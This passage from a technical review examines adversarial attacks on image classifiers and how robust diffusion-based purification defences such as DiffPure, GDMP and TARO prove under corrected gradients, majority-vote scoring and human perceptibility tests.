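$$\tilde x(i,j) = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{\substack{|a|\le 1,\ |b|\le 2\\ (a,b)\neq(0,0)}} x(i+a,\,j+b).$$

If an attacker moves each value up or down by 8 at random, the average of 14 such changes has a standard deviation of only about 2.1. Real attack patterns are less random, so less of the change cancels. But if the attacker lowers every red value in a shirt by 200, the average also falls by 200.

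The second step restores the lost detail. ResShift, a diffusion model trained to sharpen degraded pictures, starts from the blurred image with noise added and produces a sharp one in 15 steps. Because it is guided by the blurred image throughout, it can run its whole denoising process without losing the object in the picture. The defence takes 1.1 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 13.3 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware.

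Against AutoAttack at 8/255 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was 55.9% accurate with blurring alone, 41.2% with restoration alone and 67.6% with both. DiffPure alone gave 43.9%, and blurring the images first raised this to 65.3%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the blur, which takes almost no time to compute.

Against AdvDiff, the defence raised accuracy from DiffPure's 24.8% to 42.2%. Its gain against DiffAttack, from 59.2% to 65.5%, is less impressive because clean accuracy also rose, from 68.2% to 75.3%, and both defences kept 87% of their clean accuracy under attack. Fine-tuning the restoration model on blurred and attacked images added about one point against either attack. Dai, Wang and colleagues did not test a recolouring attack, against which the arithmetic of averaging suggests the defence would help least. They also left adversarially trained models out of the unrestricted tests,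 arguing that adversarial training has a different threat model.

Whether unrestricted examples lie near the decision boundary depends on how far past it the attacker moves them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested Latent-HSJA, which keeps its images on the boundary while moving them closer to the original photograph. Many of these images returned to the correct class when saved as ordinary 8-bit files, so blurring would probably defeat them too. An attacker who expects a blur can move the images further past the boundary.

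The defence's white-box scores should not be trusted, because its code performs the blur in a way that blocks gradients, so the attack follows gradients only through the diffusion part. Dai, Wang and colleagues present this blocking, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, as an advantage and suggest that other purifiers adopt it. Averaging neighbours is linear, so an attacker can easily write down its exact gradient and treat any later rounding as if it did nothing. In the one test that avoids the blocked gradient by approximating the defence (BPDA, on CIFAR-10), the version without fine-tuning scored 81.2%, level with DiffPure's 81.6%, whereas it had led by 11 points under AutoAttack on the same dataset.

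### Purification keeps what already looks natural

Diffusion purification relies on noise to drown the attack. With pixel values rescaled to run from $-1$ to $1$, as diffusion models usually require, a change of 8/255 becomes $16/255 \approx 0.063$ and a change of 200/255 becomes $400/255 \approx 1.57$. Suppose that DiffPure adds noise until the signal's squared weight $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, which is close to its CIFAR-10 setting. The signal is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$:

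| Change to a colour value | After scaling by 0.95 | Compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.06 | about a fifth of its standard deviation |
| 200/255 | 1.49 | nearly five times its standard deviation |

The noise hides the small change, but the colour shift remains obvious even at a single pixel. To reduce the colour shift to one standard deviation of the noise, the defender must lower $\bar\alpha_t$ to about 0.29. That much noise would also obscure most of the edges and markings that identify the object, since few of them differ from their surroundings by as much as 200.

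Purification works very well when the change is small. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, altered the strength and position of an image's frequency components, its pixel values, or combinations of these, while heavily penalising the L2 size of the change. The pixel version reduced a ViT-B's accuracy to 0.2%. Purification raised it to 74.5%, close to the 76.0% accuracy on purified clean images. The frequency versions gave nearly the same result.

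Images made by a diffusion model have a further advantage against purifiers, because a purifier moves its input towards images to which its own diffusion model assigns high probability, and an attack image from a similar model already has high probability. Dai, Liang and Xiao describe AdvDiff's generation process as itself a kind of denoising. Hu and colleagues found that DiffPure noticeably lowered the success rate of MI-FGSM, a pixel-bounded attack, but raised AdvDiff's.

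The purifiers' poor results cannot be mainly due to the attack and the purifier using the same diffusion model, which is the explanation Dai, Wang and colleagues give. Using a different model helps only a little. Under AdvDiff, DiffPure kept 23% of its unattacked accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the models match, and 27% on ImageNet, where DiffPure normally uses a different model from the one that made the images. Some of AdvDiff's images may also have stopped showing the intended object, in which case no purifier could restore the label.

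However, an adversarial change can survive purification but no longer fool the classifier. In Pan and colleagues' test on Mixer-B, DiffPure lowered the success rate of cAdv from 100% to 60.8%, and that of ReColorAdv, an attack that recolours images within a limit, from 97.8% to 50.0%. The broad colour changes presumably remained, but the noise and redrawing altered their exact values, which the attacker had tuned to this classifier. SAE and NCF are less finely tuned, which may be why purification did nothing to stop them in Jiang and colleagues' test.

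In Pan and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure reduced IDATA's success rate by only 6.8 points, the smallest drop for any attack. They attribute this to IDATA's restriction to coarse structure, which is consistent with the figures. But their ablation doesn't measure success after purification, so it doesn't establish that the restriction caused the smaller drop.

### Most of these attackers ignored the defence

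Nearly all the success rates above come from images made without knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knew the defence could do at least as well, so a high rate still counts against it, but a low rate is only weak evidence of robustness, as it was for transfer between backbones.

Blind tests can rank defences in the wrong order. In Pan and colleagues' blind tests, guided purification (GDMP), which pulls the cleaned image towards the input, reduced the success of all nine attacks by more than DiffPure did. For example, it reduced ACA's success by 21.1 points, compared with 15.8 for DiffPure. But in Li and colleagues' white-box test on CIFAR-10, guided purification was only about half as accurate as DiffPure.

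Comparisons between adversarial training and purification are often lopsided for the same reason. Amerehi and Healy report that purification averaged 66.2% accuracy on ResNet-50 across their five attacks, compared with 39.5% for adversarial training. The attacker seems to have had gradients through the adversarially trained network but not through the purifier, so purification probably faced weaker attacks.

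*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured how much the attacker's knowledge of a defence matters, though on a different kind of input. It attacked images of online shop pages that an AI agent has to read. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With a defence that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker knew about it. Each defence was tested on only 60 pages, but both drops are too large to put down to chance.

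In the main table, only the query-based attack used information from the defended model. On the four adversarially trained models, Chen, Cheng and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 15.5% after 360 queries per image and 9.6% after 720, whereas transferred ACA images reduced it to 35.4%. Steering the denoising towards a competing class lowered accuracy further, to 5.5%.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues did not test their attack on a purifier, and none of the four papers in the main table reports an unrestricted attack optimised through a purifier. Researchers have already done this with pixel-bounded attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite attacks that break diffusion-based defences by backpropagating gradients through the whole denoising chain, one segment at a time to save memory.

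## Whether diffusion purification is as robust as reported

Nie and colleagues reported in 2022 that their purifier, DiffPure, kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Later tests within the same limit have measured accuracies from 10% to 92%. These tests differed mainly in how they computed the purifier's gradients and counted its random purifications. In the most careful tests, DiffPure kept about 40% to 48% accuracy when allowed to combine several purifications of each image. Its accuracy falls almost to zero under an attack bounded by perceptual distance.

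### Computing gradients through a purifier

A white-box attacker needs to know how each colour value of the input image affects the classifier's loss. When a diffusion model purifies the image first, that effect passes through every denoising step. DiffPure takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10, and each step runs a network with tens of layers, so the whole computation is thousands of layers deep.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three resulting problems. Gradients can vanish or explode over so many layers. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, stores every layer's intermediate values, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. The purifier also draws fresh noise on every run, so the gradient changes each time.

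In principle the calculation is only the chain rule. If $x(t)$ is the image at noise level $t$ and one denoising step lowers the level by $h$, then

$$\nabla_{x(t)} L = \left(\frac{\partial x(t-h)}{\partial x(t)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{x(t-h)} L.$$

The attacker starts from the gradient at the purified image $x(0)$ and applies the formula 100 times to get back to the noised image. The matrix at each step depends on the image at that step, so the attacker needs all the intermediate images again on the way back. BPDA avoids this by computing the gradient as if the purifier did nothing.

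Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which treats the backward pass as a second differential equation. A numerical solver solves this equation from the purified image towards the noised one, reconstructing the intermediate images along the way. This needs little memory, but the solver's errors make the gradient less accurate.

Lee and Kim proposed computing the attack's gradient through a surrogate purifier, in which the diffusion model removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker might run 10 steps instead of 100 and backpropagate through those in the ordinary way. This gives the correct gradient for the shortened purifier, which approximates the gradient for the real one. The tester still purifies the finished attack image with all 100 steps.

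Checkpointing lets the attacker compute gradients through the real purifier. The attacker runs it once, saving only the image after each step and any noise needed to repeat the step. The attacker then works backwards, rerunning each step from its saved image, computing its gradient and freeing the memory before moving on to the next. The final gradient is exact if the code is correct. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) found that checkpointing roughly doubled the running time on another iterative purifier, where ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

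The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks at 8/255 using each kind of gradient, measured on one purification per image. The attacks were not identical, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Gradient | Weakness | DiffPure's accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | ignores the purifier | 81.5 | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint | contains solver errors | 74.4 | Lee and Kim |
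| Surrogate | belongs to a shorter purifier | 46.8 | Lee and Kim |
| Checkpointed | slower, and easy to get wrong | 48.1 | Kassis and colleagues |

The surrogate looks as good as the exact gradient here, but it does worse in stricter tests. When DiffPure took a majority vote over ten purifications, Kassis and colleagues measured 43.8% accuracy with the surrogate and 39.5% with exact gradients, a difference of only 11 images out of 256. Du and colleagues found a larger gap on 510 images, 50.6% against 41.8%.

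### What the attacks of 2023 and 2024 corrected

Lee and Kim mainly corrected how the gradient was computed. Switching from the adjoint method to the surrogate lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 27.5 points. For guided purification (GDMP), switching from BPDA to the surrogate lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 24.1%. They also found that DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, the usual standard, but only 46.8% under PGD with 20 noise draws per step (EOT). They recommend PGD with EOT, backpropagating through the whole purifier where memory allows and using the surrogate otherwise.

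The advice about AutoAttack may matter less when attacks use better gradients. Du and colleagues compared PGD with APGD, the improved version of PGD inside AutoAttack, using exact gradients and 20 noise draws for both. DiffPure's accuracy was 41.8% under PGD and 42.8% under APGD.

Kang and colleagues tried to shorten the path that the gradient has to travel. Their attack shares the name DiffAttack with the unrestricted attack by Chen, Chen and colleagues but is unrelated to it. It adds a second objective that acts inside the purifier:

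$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x_t')\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at step $t$ while the purifier is adding noise, $x_t'$ is the image at the same noise level during denoising, $d$ is a distance and $\alpha(t)$ a weight. When a purifier works well, $x_t'$ stays close to $x_t$ at each step. Pushing the two images apart makes the purifier reconstruct the wrong picture, and the objective supplies gradients at intermediate steps instead of only at the end. Kang and colleagues also introduced checkpointing to attacks on purifiers. They reported accuracy more than 20 points lower on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 points lower on ImageNet than under earlier attacks.

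The new objective may have contributed little to the improvement for DiffPure, to 46.9%, since Kassis and colleagues reached 48.1% with plain AutoAttack, exact gradients and ten attack steps. They point out, as do Du and colleagues, that Kang and colleagues still used the adjoint method against DiffPure and used checkpointing only for other purifiers.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) next corrected how evaluations handle the randomness of purification. In *DiffHammer*, they argue that averaging the gradient over all purifications can give a poor attack direction, because some purifications are easy to attack and others are not. Their attack concentrates on the easy ones and needs only 10 to 30 steps. They also object to judging a random defence on a single purification, since an attacker can resubmit an image that fails the first time.

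### One purification, ten purifications or a vote

Suppose a tester purifies each of $S$ attacked images $N$ times. Let $A_{j,i}$ be 1 if the classifier gets the $i$-th purification of image $j$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Single-purification accuracy looks at one purification per image:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{single}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} A_{j,1}.$$

Worst-case accuracy, which requires all $N$ purifications to be correct, is

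$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \max_{i \le N} A_{j,i}.$$

Majority-vote accuracy measures a different version of the defence, which purifies each input several times and returns the most frequent label.

Measured robustness depends heavily on whether an attack counts as successful after any one error or only when the majority vote is wrong. Suppose each purification of an image has an independent 5% chance of ending in an error. The chance of at least one error in ten tries is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, while the chance of six or more errors is about three in a million. However, voting helps only while errors are uncommon. If the attacker raises the chance of one particular wrong label to 60%, a vote over 128 purifications gives that label about 99% of the time.

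Wang and colleagues justify the worst-case measure by citing systems such as login pages, which allow a limited number of attempts before blocking a user. Kassis and colleagues add that someone trying to get past a spam or phishing filter can often retry without limit. For such uses, deciding from a single purification is unreliable, even if the average error rate is low.

Worst-case scores can nevertheless make an attack look stronger than it is. In the tests by Kassis and colleagues, the attacker checks ten purifications after every step and stops at the first misclassification. Over 100 steps, an image can be purified and classified up to 1,000 times. If each purification had a constant 0.1% chance of leading to an error, the image would be misclassified at least once about 63% of the time. Kassis and colleagues also compare worst-case accuracy under attack with clean accuracy after a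 single purification. Unattacked images would sometimes be misclassified over repeated purifications too, so part of the apparent damage comes from the purifier's randomness.

### Errors in the exact gradients

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in earlier checkpointing code, including code that was supposed to give exact gradients. One was a rounding error that arose because a common software library stored the time $t$ in a different number format from the code that reran the steps. The two passes therefore used slightly different noise levels, and over DiffPure's 100 steps the resulting gradient error grew as large as the gradient itself.

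Earlier attacks on guided purifiers had a more basic problem. GDMP uses the incoming image at every denoising step, so the attacker's change affects the result through each step as well as through the starting image. The earlier attacks accounted only for the effect through the starting image. Accounting for the other effects requires second derivatives, because the guidance is itself a gradient, and standard software doesn't track these by default.

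The code for DiffHammer saved images from a purifier with small steps, then computed gradients as though the steps between them had been larger. Many attacks also averaged over too few noise draws, typically 10 to 20. The variation between repeated gradient estimates kept falling until about 64 draws.

Kassis and colleagues demonstrated most of these errors on single CIFAR-10 images, but the errors also had a large effect on measured accuracy. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked purifiers with checkpointed gradients, then purified each final image 20 times and counted any misclassification as a success for the attacker. They measured 56.3% accuracy for DiffPure and 41.0% for GDMP. Kassis and colleagues used the same rule with corrected gradients and measured 30.9% and 10.6%.

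MimicDiffusion is an extreme case because it generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The attacks in its original evaluation therefore had no useful gradient, and its accuracy appeared to stay above 92%. Kassis and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one version from 92.7% to 25.8% when measured by majority vote, and to 2.7% in the worst case.

### DiffPure and GDMP under AutoAttack

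For their main test, Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack against a WideResNet-70-16 classifier on 256 CIFAR-10 images. The attack ran for up to 100 steps, with ten noise draws per step and changes of up to 8/255. Each decision used ten purifications. They also rebuilt the attacks by Kang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues with exact gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, majority vote |
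|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| Kang and colleagues, exact gradients | 15.63 | 39.45 | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| DiffHammer, exact gradients | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

On clean images, the majority vote was correct 91.0% of the time with DiffPure and 92.2% with GDMP. Guidance again makes purification much weaker under attack.

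Kassis and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for purifiers are unnecessary once the gradients are right, and the table supports this for majority votes. They also attribute DiffHammer's lower worst-case score against DiffPure to chance. This is less convincing, because the difference is 18 images out of 256 and DiffHammer was designed to exploit single vulnerable purifications. However, it had no such advantage against GDMP.

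Voting over more purifications helps. When both the attack and the vote used 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 47.7% and GDMP's from 16.8% to 32.8%, even though the attacker also had better gradient estimates. Purifying one CIFAR-10 image 128 times took 26.5 seconds on an A100, compared with 5.3 seconds for a single purification.

The paper also has a theoretical argument. A purifier is supposed to return natural-looking images whatever it receives, but its denoiser is itself a vulnerable neural network. An attacker who follows the gradient through the denoiser can find inputs that make it produce misclassified images. The theorem treats the attack as changing the denoiser's weights, though only the input changes. It doesn't estimate how much accuracy an attack will remove, so the case against purifiers depends on the experiments.

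### The low-frequency attack

The accuracy DiffPure retains under a vote comes largely from noise, which hides changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel. Kassis and colleagues therefore adapted UnMarker, a method for removing watermarks from images, into an attack whose changes extend smoothly over neighbouring pixels.

The attack passes the picture through a chain of learned filters. A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere and damages the whole picture, whereas here every pixel has its own weights, which the attacker optimises. A further term gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so edges stay fairly sharp. The attacker also adds a direct change $\delta$ to the pixels before filtering, so the attack can introduce new colour values, which the filters then spread. With $F_\theta$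 for the filters, $g$ for the purifier and $d$ for the LPIPS distance, the search is

$$\max_{\theta,\,\delta}\; L\big(f(g(x')), y\big) - c\,\max\{0,\; d(x,x') - 0.05\}, \qquad x' = F_\theta(x+\delta).$$

The penalty is zero while the image stays within an LPIPS distance of 0.05 and rises very steeply beyond it. The attack discards any result that exceeds this limit. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar penalty in perceptual adversarial training, but the filters and the exact gradient through $g$ are new.

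Under majority vote, every purified classifier failed almost completely:

| Dataset | Purifier | Classifiers tested | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 3 | 72.5–77.3 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | GDMP | 3 | 71.9–75.0 | 0.00–0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 2 | 92.2 | 2.73–3.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | GDMP | 2 | 92.2–93.4 | 0.00–0.39 |

The votes used 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Using more would probably not help DiffPure, since the attack makes purified images usually get the wrong label.

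An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 did no better, keeping 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues suggest that training on low-frequency images might help, but the attacker can vary the number, size and weights of the filters, so a defender would have to cover a very large family of attacks.

This attack has a perceptual limit, an LPIPS distance of 0.05, so unlike an unrestricted attack it cannot turn a red shirt maroon if that exceeds the limit. Jiang and colleagues measured average LPIPS distances of 0.23 and 0.37 for images from the unrestricted attacks APA-GC and ACA. They may have used a different version of the metric, but their figures suggest that 0.05 is a tight limit. An unrestricted attacker could use any of the low-frequency images that keep their true label. If nearly all of the images keep it, these purifiers would have almost no accuracy left against a white-box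 unrestricted attack.

Nie and colleagues had used StAdv, an attack that warps images, to show DiffPure's strengths. StAdv also defeated all the purified classifiers once it had correct gradients, but Kassis and colleagues set it aside because it badly damaged the ImageNet pictures.

### What MEFA found with exact gradients

Du and colleagues developed MEFA, which uses checkpointed gradients but separates the attack from the scoring. They checked that their gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million. After each attack, they saved a final image, purified it 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. A chance misclassification during the attack therefore counts as a success only if the saved image is also misclassified when the outputs are averaged.

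On 510 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, DiffPure kept 42.8% accuracy under APGD and 41.8% under PGD. A second purifier, built on a discrete diffusion model, kept about 35% under either attack. The DiffPure results are close to the 39.5% and 47.7% that Kassis and colleagues measured by majority vote, despite different classifiers and images. Li and colleagues measured 45.8% with another implementation. These results agree far better than the earlier ones, and all are well below the 67% to 75% of the best adversarially trained models under AutoAttack at the same limit.

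Du and colleagues also used the saved images to recheck older attacks. On images from the attack by Kang and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.6% over 50 purifications, compared with 46.9% in the original paper. With the adjoint method, the attack had hardly any effect. DiffPure still classified 91.7% of 100 attacked images correctly, compared with 93.3% of clean ones. Du and colleagues argue that stopping at the first failure overstates how well an attack works.

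They also measured how unreliable a single purification is. In three runs on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50.

The most dramatic result is for an older purifier, proposed in *Stochastic Security* by Hill, Mitchell and Zhu. Hill also co-wrote MEFA. The purifier cleans an image with 1,500 small random steps under an energy-based model, a network that gives low values to natural images. *Stochastic Security* reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA and EOT. For MEFA, Du and colleagues retrained the energy-based model with smoother internal functions so that its second derivatives would not vanish. This modified defence had 6.1% accuracy when attacked with exact gradients, compared with 49.8% under BPDA.

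On ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255, the MEFA attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% on a ResNet-50 and 34% on a WideResNet-50-2, compared with 40.9% and 44.4% in the original paper. These figures come from only 100 images.

### Randomness as the source of robustness

Liu and colleagues accept that diffusion models remove adversarial changes poorly and attribute most of the robustness to randomness. They tested this by giving the attacker the exact noise values that two purifiers would draw. One purifier used random noise before and during denoising, and the other used it only before. Both lost nearly all their robustness when the attacker knew every random value. The first purifier kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise.

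Their explanation is that the best attack direction changes with the noise. Averaging over many draws gives a direction that works moderately well for most draws but very well for none. Increasing the number of draws per step from one to ten lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 69.0% to 56.0%.

This kind of randomness may be a real defence, although *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the worry that it merely masks gradients. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh random numbers as a legitimate secret, and an attacker can predict them only by discovering the random number generator's seed. Some benefit remains even when the attacker has exact gradients, since DiffPure gains about eight points from voting over 128 purifications instead of ten. The results of Kassis and colleagues show that Liu and colleagues overestimated this benefit because errors in their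 gradients weakened their attack. Randomness gave almost no protection against the low-frequency attack.

Liu and colleagues propose adversarial training for the diffusion model itself, so that it learns to remove changes that fool a classifier and the defence doesn't rely on randomness alone. Li and colleagues took a similar approach with ADBM.

### TARO's reported resistance

In May 2026, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, reported a purifier that withstands the low-frequency attack. TARO improves the incoming image through a series of small updates, usually 20. For each update it makes two copies of the current image, adds light noise to one and heavier noise to the other, and denoises both in a single step. The lightly noised copy gives a detailed estimate $u_f$, which may still contain part of the attack. The other gives a coarse estimate $u_c$, which has lost detail. TARO then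 moves the image towards

$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

If the coarse estimate of a colour value is 100 and the detailed one is 110, $\gamma = 1.4$ gives a target of 114. The target goes past the detailed estimate to restore what the heavier noise removed.

TARO-2-AA, the version tested against the low-frequency attack, combines TARO with AAOpt, an earlier purifier by Wesego and Rooshenas. It has a second network that learned from attack images what adversarial changes look like. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

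| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | AAOpt | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT, 8/255 | one-step approximation | 85.1 | 88.3 | 86.9 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | full | 85.5 | 71.1 | 87.5 |
| Low-frequency, made against a DiffPure-style purifier | none (transfer attack) | 93.2 | not reported | 94.7 |
| Low-frequency, made against the purifier itself | not stated | 85.4 | not reported | 90.1 |

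The low-frequency attack reduced the DiffPure-style purifier's accuracy to 0.0%, as expected from the results of Kassis and colleagues. The direct attack on TARO used 64 images in each of three trials. Even if all three trials used the same 64 images, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about seven points, so chance can't explain the difference from zero. The sample is too small to show that TARO-2-AA is better than AAOpt.

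A more serious doubt is whether the attack was adaptive enough. Wesego and Rooshenas optimised the images against TARO, with 20 noise draws per step, but they don't say whether the gradient went through all the updates. They describe full gradients only for AutoAttack, which they ran on 128 images. In that test, plain TARO's accuracy was 17 points lower than under PGD with approximate gradients, but TARO-2-AA did not lose accuracy.

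The paper itself gives a striking example of how much the gradient can matter for purifiers of this kind. CLIPure, another purifier that optimises the image, had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for its two versions under AutoAttack. Wesego and Rooshenas reduced both to 0.0% by correcting the gradient. If the purifier updates an image $z$ by taking steps of size $\eta$ down the gradient of some objective $G$, the derivative of one update is

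$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 G(z_k).$$

The second term measures how the purifier's correction changes when the attacker changes the image. Software drops this term unless the tester requests it, which leaves only the identity matrix $I$ and turns the supposedly white-box attack into BPDA.

TARO's updates also treat the target $u$ as a constant, which could similarly block gradients. When Wesego and Rooshenas removed this feature to test its effect, the accuracy of a three-copy version under PGD fell only from 88.6% to 87.1%. But their main PGD tests use the one-step approximation, and they mention no other gradient for this check, so it is probably weak evidence about attacks that use gradients through the full path.

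The direct low-frequency attack had suspiciously little effect. TARO-2-AA classifies about 92.6% of clean images correctly, so the attack lowered its accuracy by only two or three points, while the same kind of attack defeated every purifier that Kassis and colleagues tried. Either the optimisation and the second network make a very large difference, or the attacker's gradients were poor. Five updates of TARO-2-AA on 128 images take 1.45 seconds on an A100, so repeating the low-frequency attack with full gradients on a few hundred images should be feasible.

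## Whether the attack images keep their label and look real

Accuracy under attack is a fair measure of a defence only if the attacked images still match their labels. If an attack turns a great white shark into a tiger shark, a classifier that answers "tiger shark" is right, but the usual scoring counts the image as a successful attack. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fitted their labels, even with changes of at most 8/255. Unrestricted attacks have no such limit, so people have to look at the images.

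Whether an image keeps its label is a separate question from whether it looks real. A cyclist with a bright green face is still a cyclist, but the picture has obviously been edited. A diffusion model that turns a dog into a cat may produce a realistic photograph for which the original label is wrong. SCOOTER, the most careful human study of unrestricted attacks, asked people only whether images looked modified, so most of the evidence about labels has to come from other sources.

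### Whether people still see the right object

Poursaeed and colleagues tested whether 4,800 images from their StyleGAN attack kept their labels. Half had altered noise variables and half had altered style variables, which change the picture more. Three crowd workers chose a label for each image from a list. Their majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of all images, 99.7% of the noise-based ones and 98.7% of the style-based ones.

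The task was fairly easy, though, because the images came from twelve broad classes (ten kinds of scene, plus cars and cats) and the attack stopped as soon as the classifier was wrong. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them breeds and species that most people can't tell apart, so a change too small to turn a bedroom into a kitchen could still turn one breed of terrier into another.

Poursaeed and colleagues also asked workers whether images were real or generated. The workers called 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN images real, compared with 74.3% of noise-based and 70.8% of style-based attack images. The attacks therefore lowered this rate by at most four percentage points, though the comparison was with generated images rather than photographs.

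Older results were less reassuring. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019), ten people judged attacked handwritten digits. They found the images semantically sound 100% of the time for the paper's own attack, 85.9% for that of Song and colleagues and 76.7% for PGD. For the PGD images, they reported no visual cues supporting the classifier's wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. The pilot used just 50 digits, and the researchers were comparing their own method with rivals. Still, PGD is a norm-bounded attack, here with a generous limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a distance limit does not by itself protect the label.

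Results also depend on how strictly a study defines "the same". *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* used photographs of specific things, such as one corgi, and asked people whether the attacked image still showed the same item. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recolouring attack NCF scored 0.19, and the diffusion attacks ACA and DiffAttack scored 0.28 and 0.76. NCF's low score is weak evidence that its images lose their class, because a yellow rubber duck recoloured purple is still a rubber duck, though arguably not the same one.

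### How SCOOTER tested whether images look real

Fazlija and colleagues started with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and removed those that showed no object from the 1,000 classes or more than one. A picture of a starfish beside a sea anemone, for example, has two correct labels, so an attack that changes the classifier's answer from one to the other has not fooled it. From the remaining 39,394 images, they selected up to three per class that the target model classified correctly with high confidence. They also removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, coloured borders or filters, since viewers might take these for signs of an attack. The final set had 2,966 images.

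Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench against changes of up to 4/255. They ran three recolouring attacks (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP), with settings from the original papers. AdvPP steers a diffusion model towards a wrong label while keeping its output close to the original picture.

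Participants first took a colour-vision test, because colour-blind viewers would probably miss many of the changes. They also had to find the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 106 images one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 successful images from a single attack and six attention checks. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Of 599 people invited, 346 passed the checks and finished, giving 17,300 ratings each for real and attacked images.

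An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for showing that an attack is imperceptible. It starts from the assumption that real and attacked images get equal ratings, and a study that is too small to detect a difference would leave that assumption standing. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. With $\mu_{real}$ and $\mu_{mod}$ as the mean ratings of real and attacked images, an attack passes only if the data reject both

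$$\mu_{real} - \mu_{mod} < -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu_{real} - \mu_{mod} > 0.2.$$

The margin of 0.2 came from simulations in which Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three studies. The mean rating of real images varied across these groups by up to about 0.2 in either direction. The simulations also indicated that 50 participants per attack were enough. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) had earlier planned for 690 in *How Real Is Real?*.

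### All six attacks failed

The table shows SCOOTER's results, with ratings by the AI model GPT-4o in the last column. The gap is the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of attacked images.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap | GPT-4o's mean rating, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2 | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 | −0.905 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 | −1.409 |
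| NCF | 92.2 | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 | −1.502 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 | −1.510 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 | 0.498 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 | −0.628 |

No attack passed, and a somewhat more lenient margin would not have changed that, because even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin. NCF fooled the model on 92.2% of images, but its images averaged −1.687, not far from "definitely modified". AdvPP fooled the model on only 8.1%, and its images averaged −0.519, about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified".

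The real photographs also got lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA studies. Participants there took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19, apparently because they had become suspicious of every image. The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is therefore a better way to compare attacks than the rating of attacked images alone. By that measure, ACA is slightly less noticeable than SemAdv, though SemAdv's images got the higher rating.

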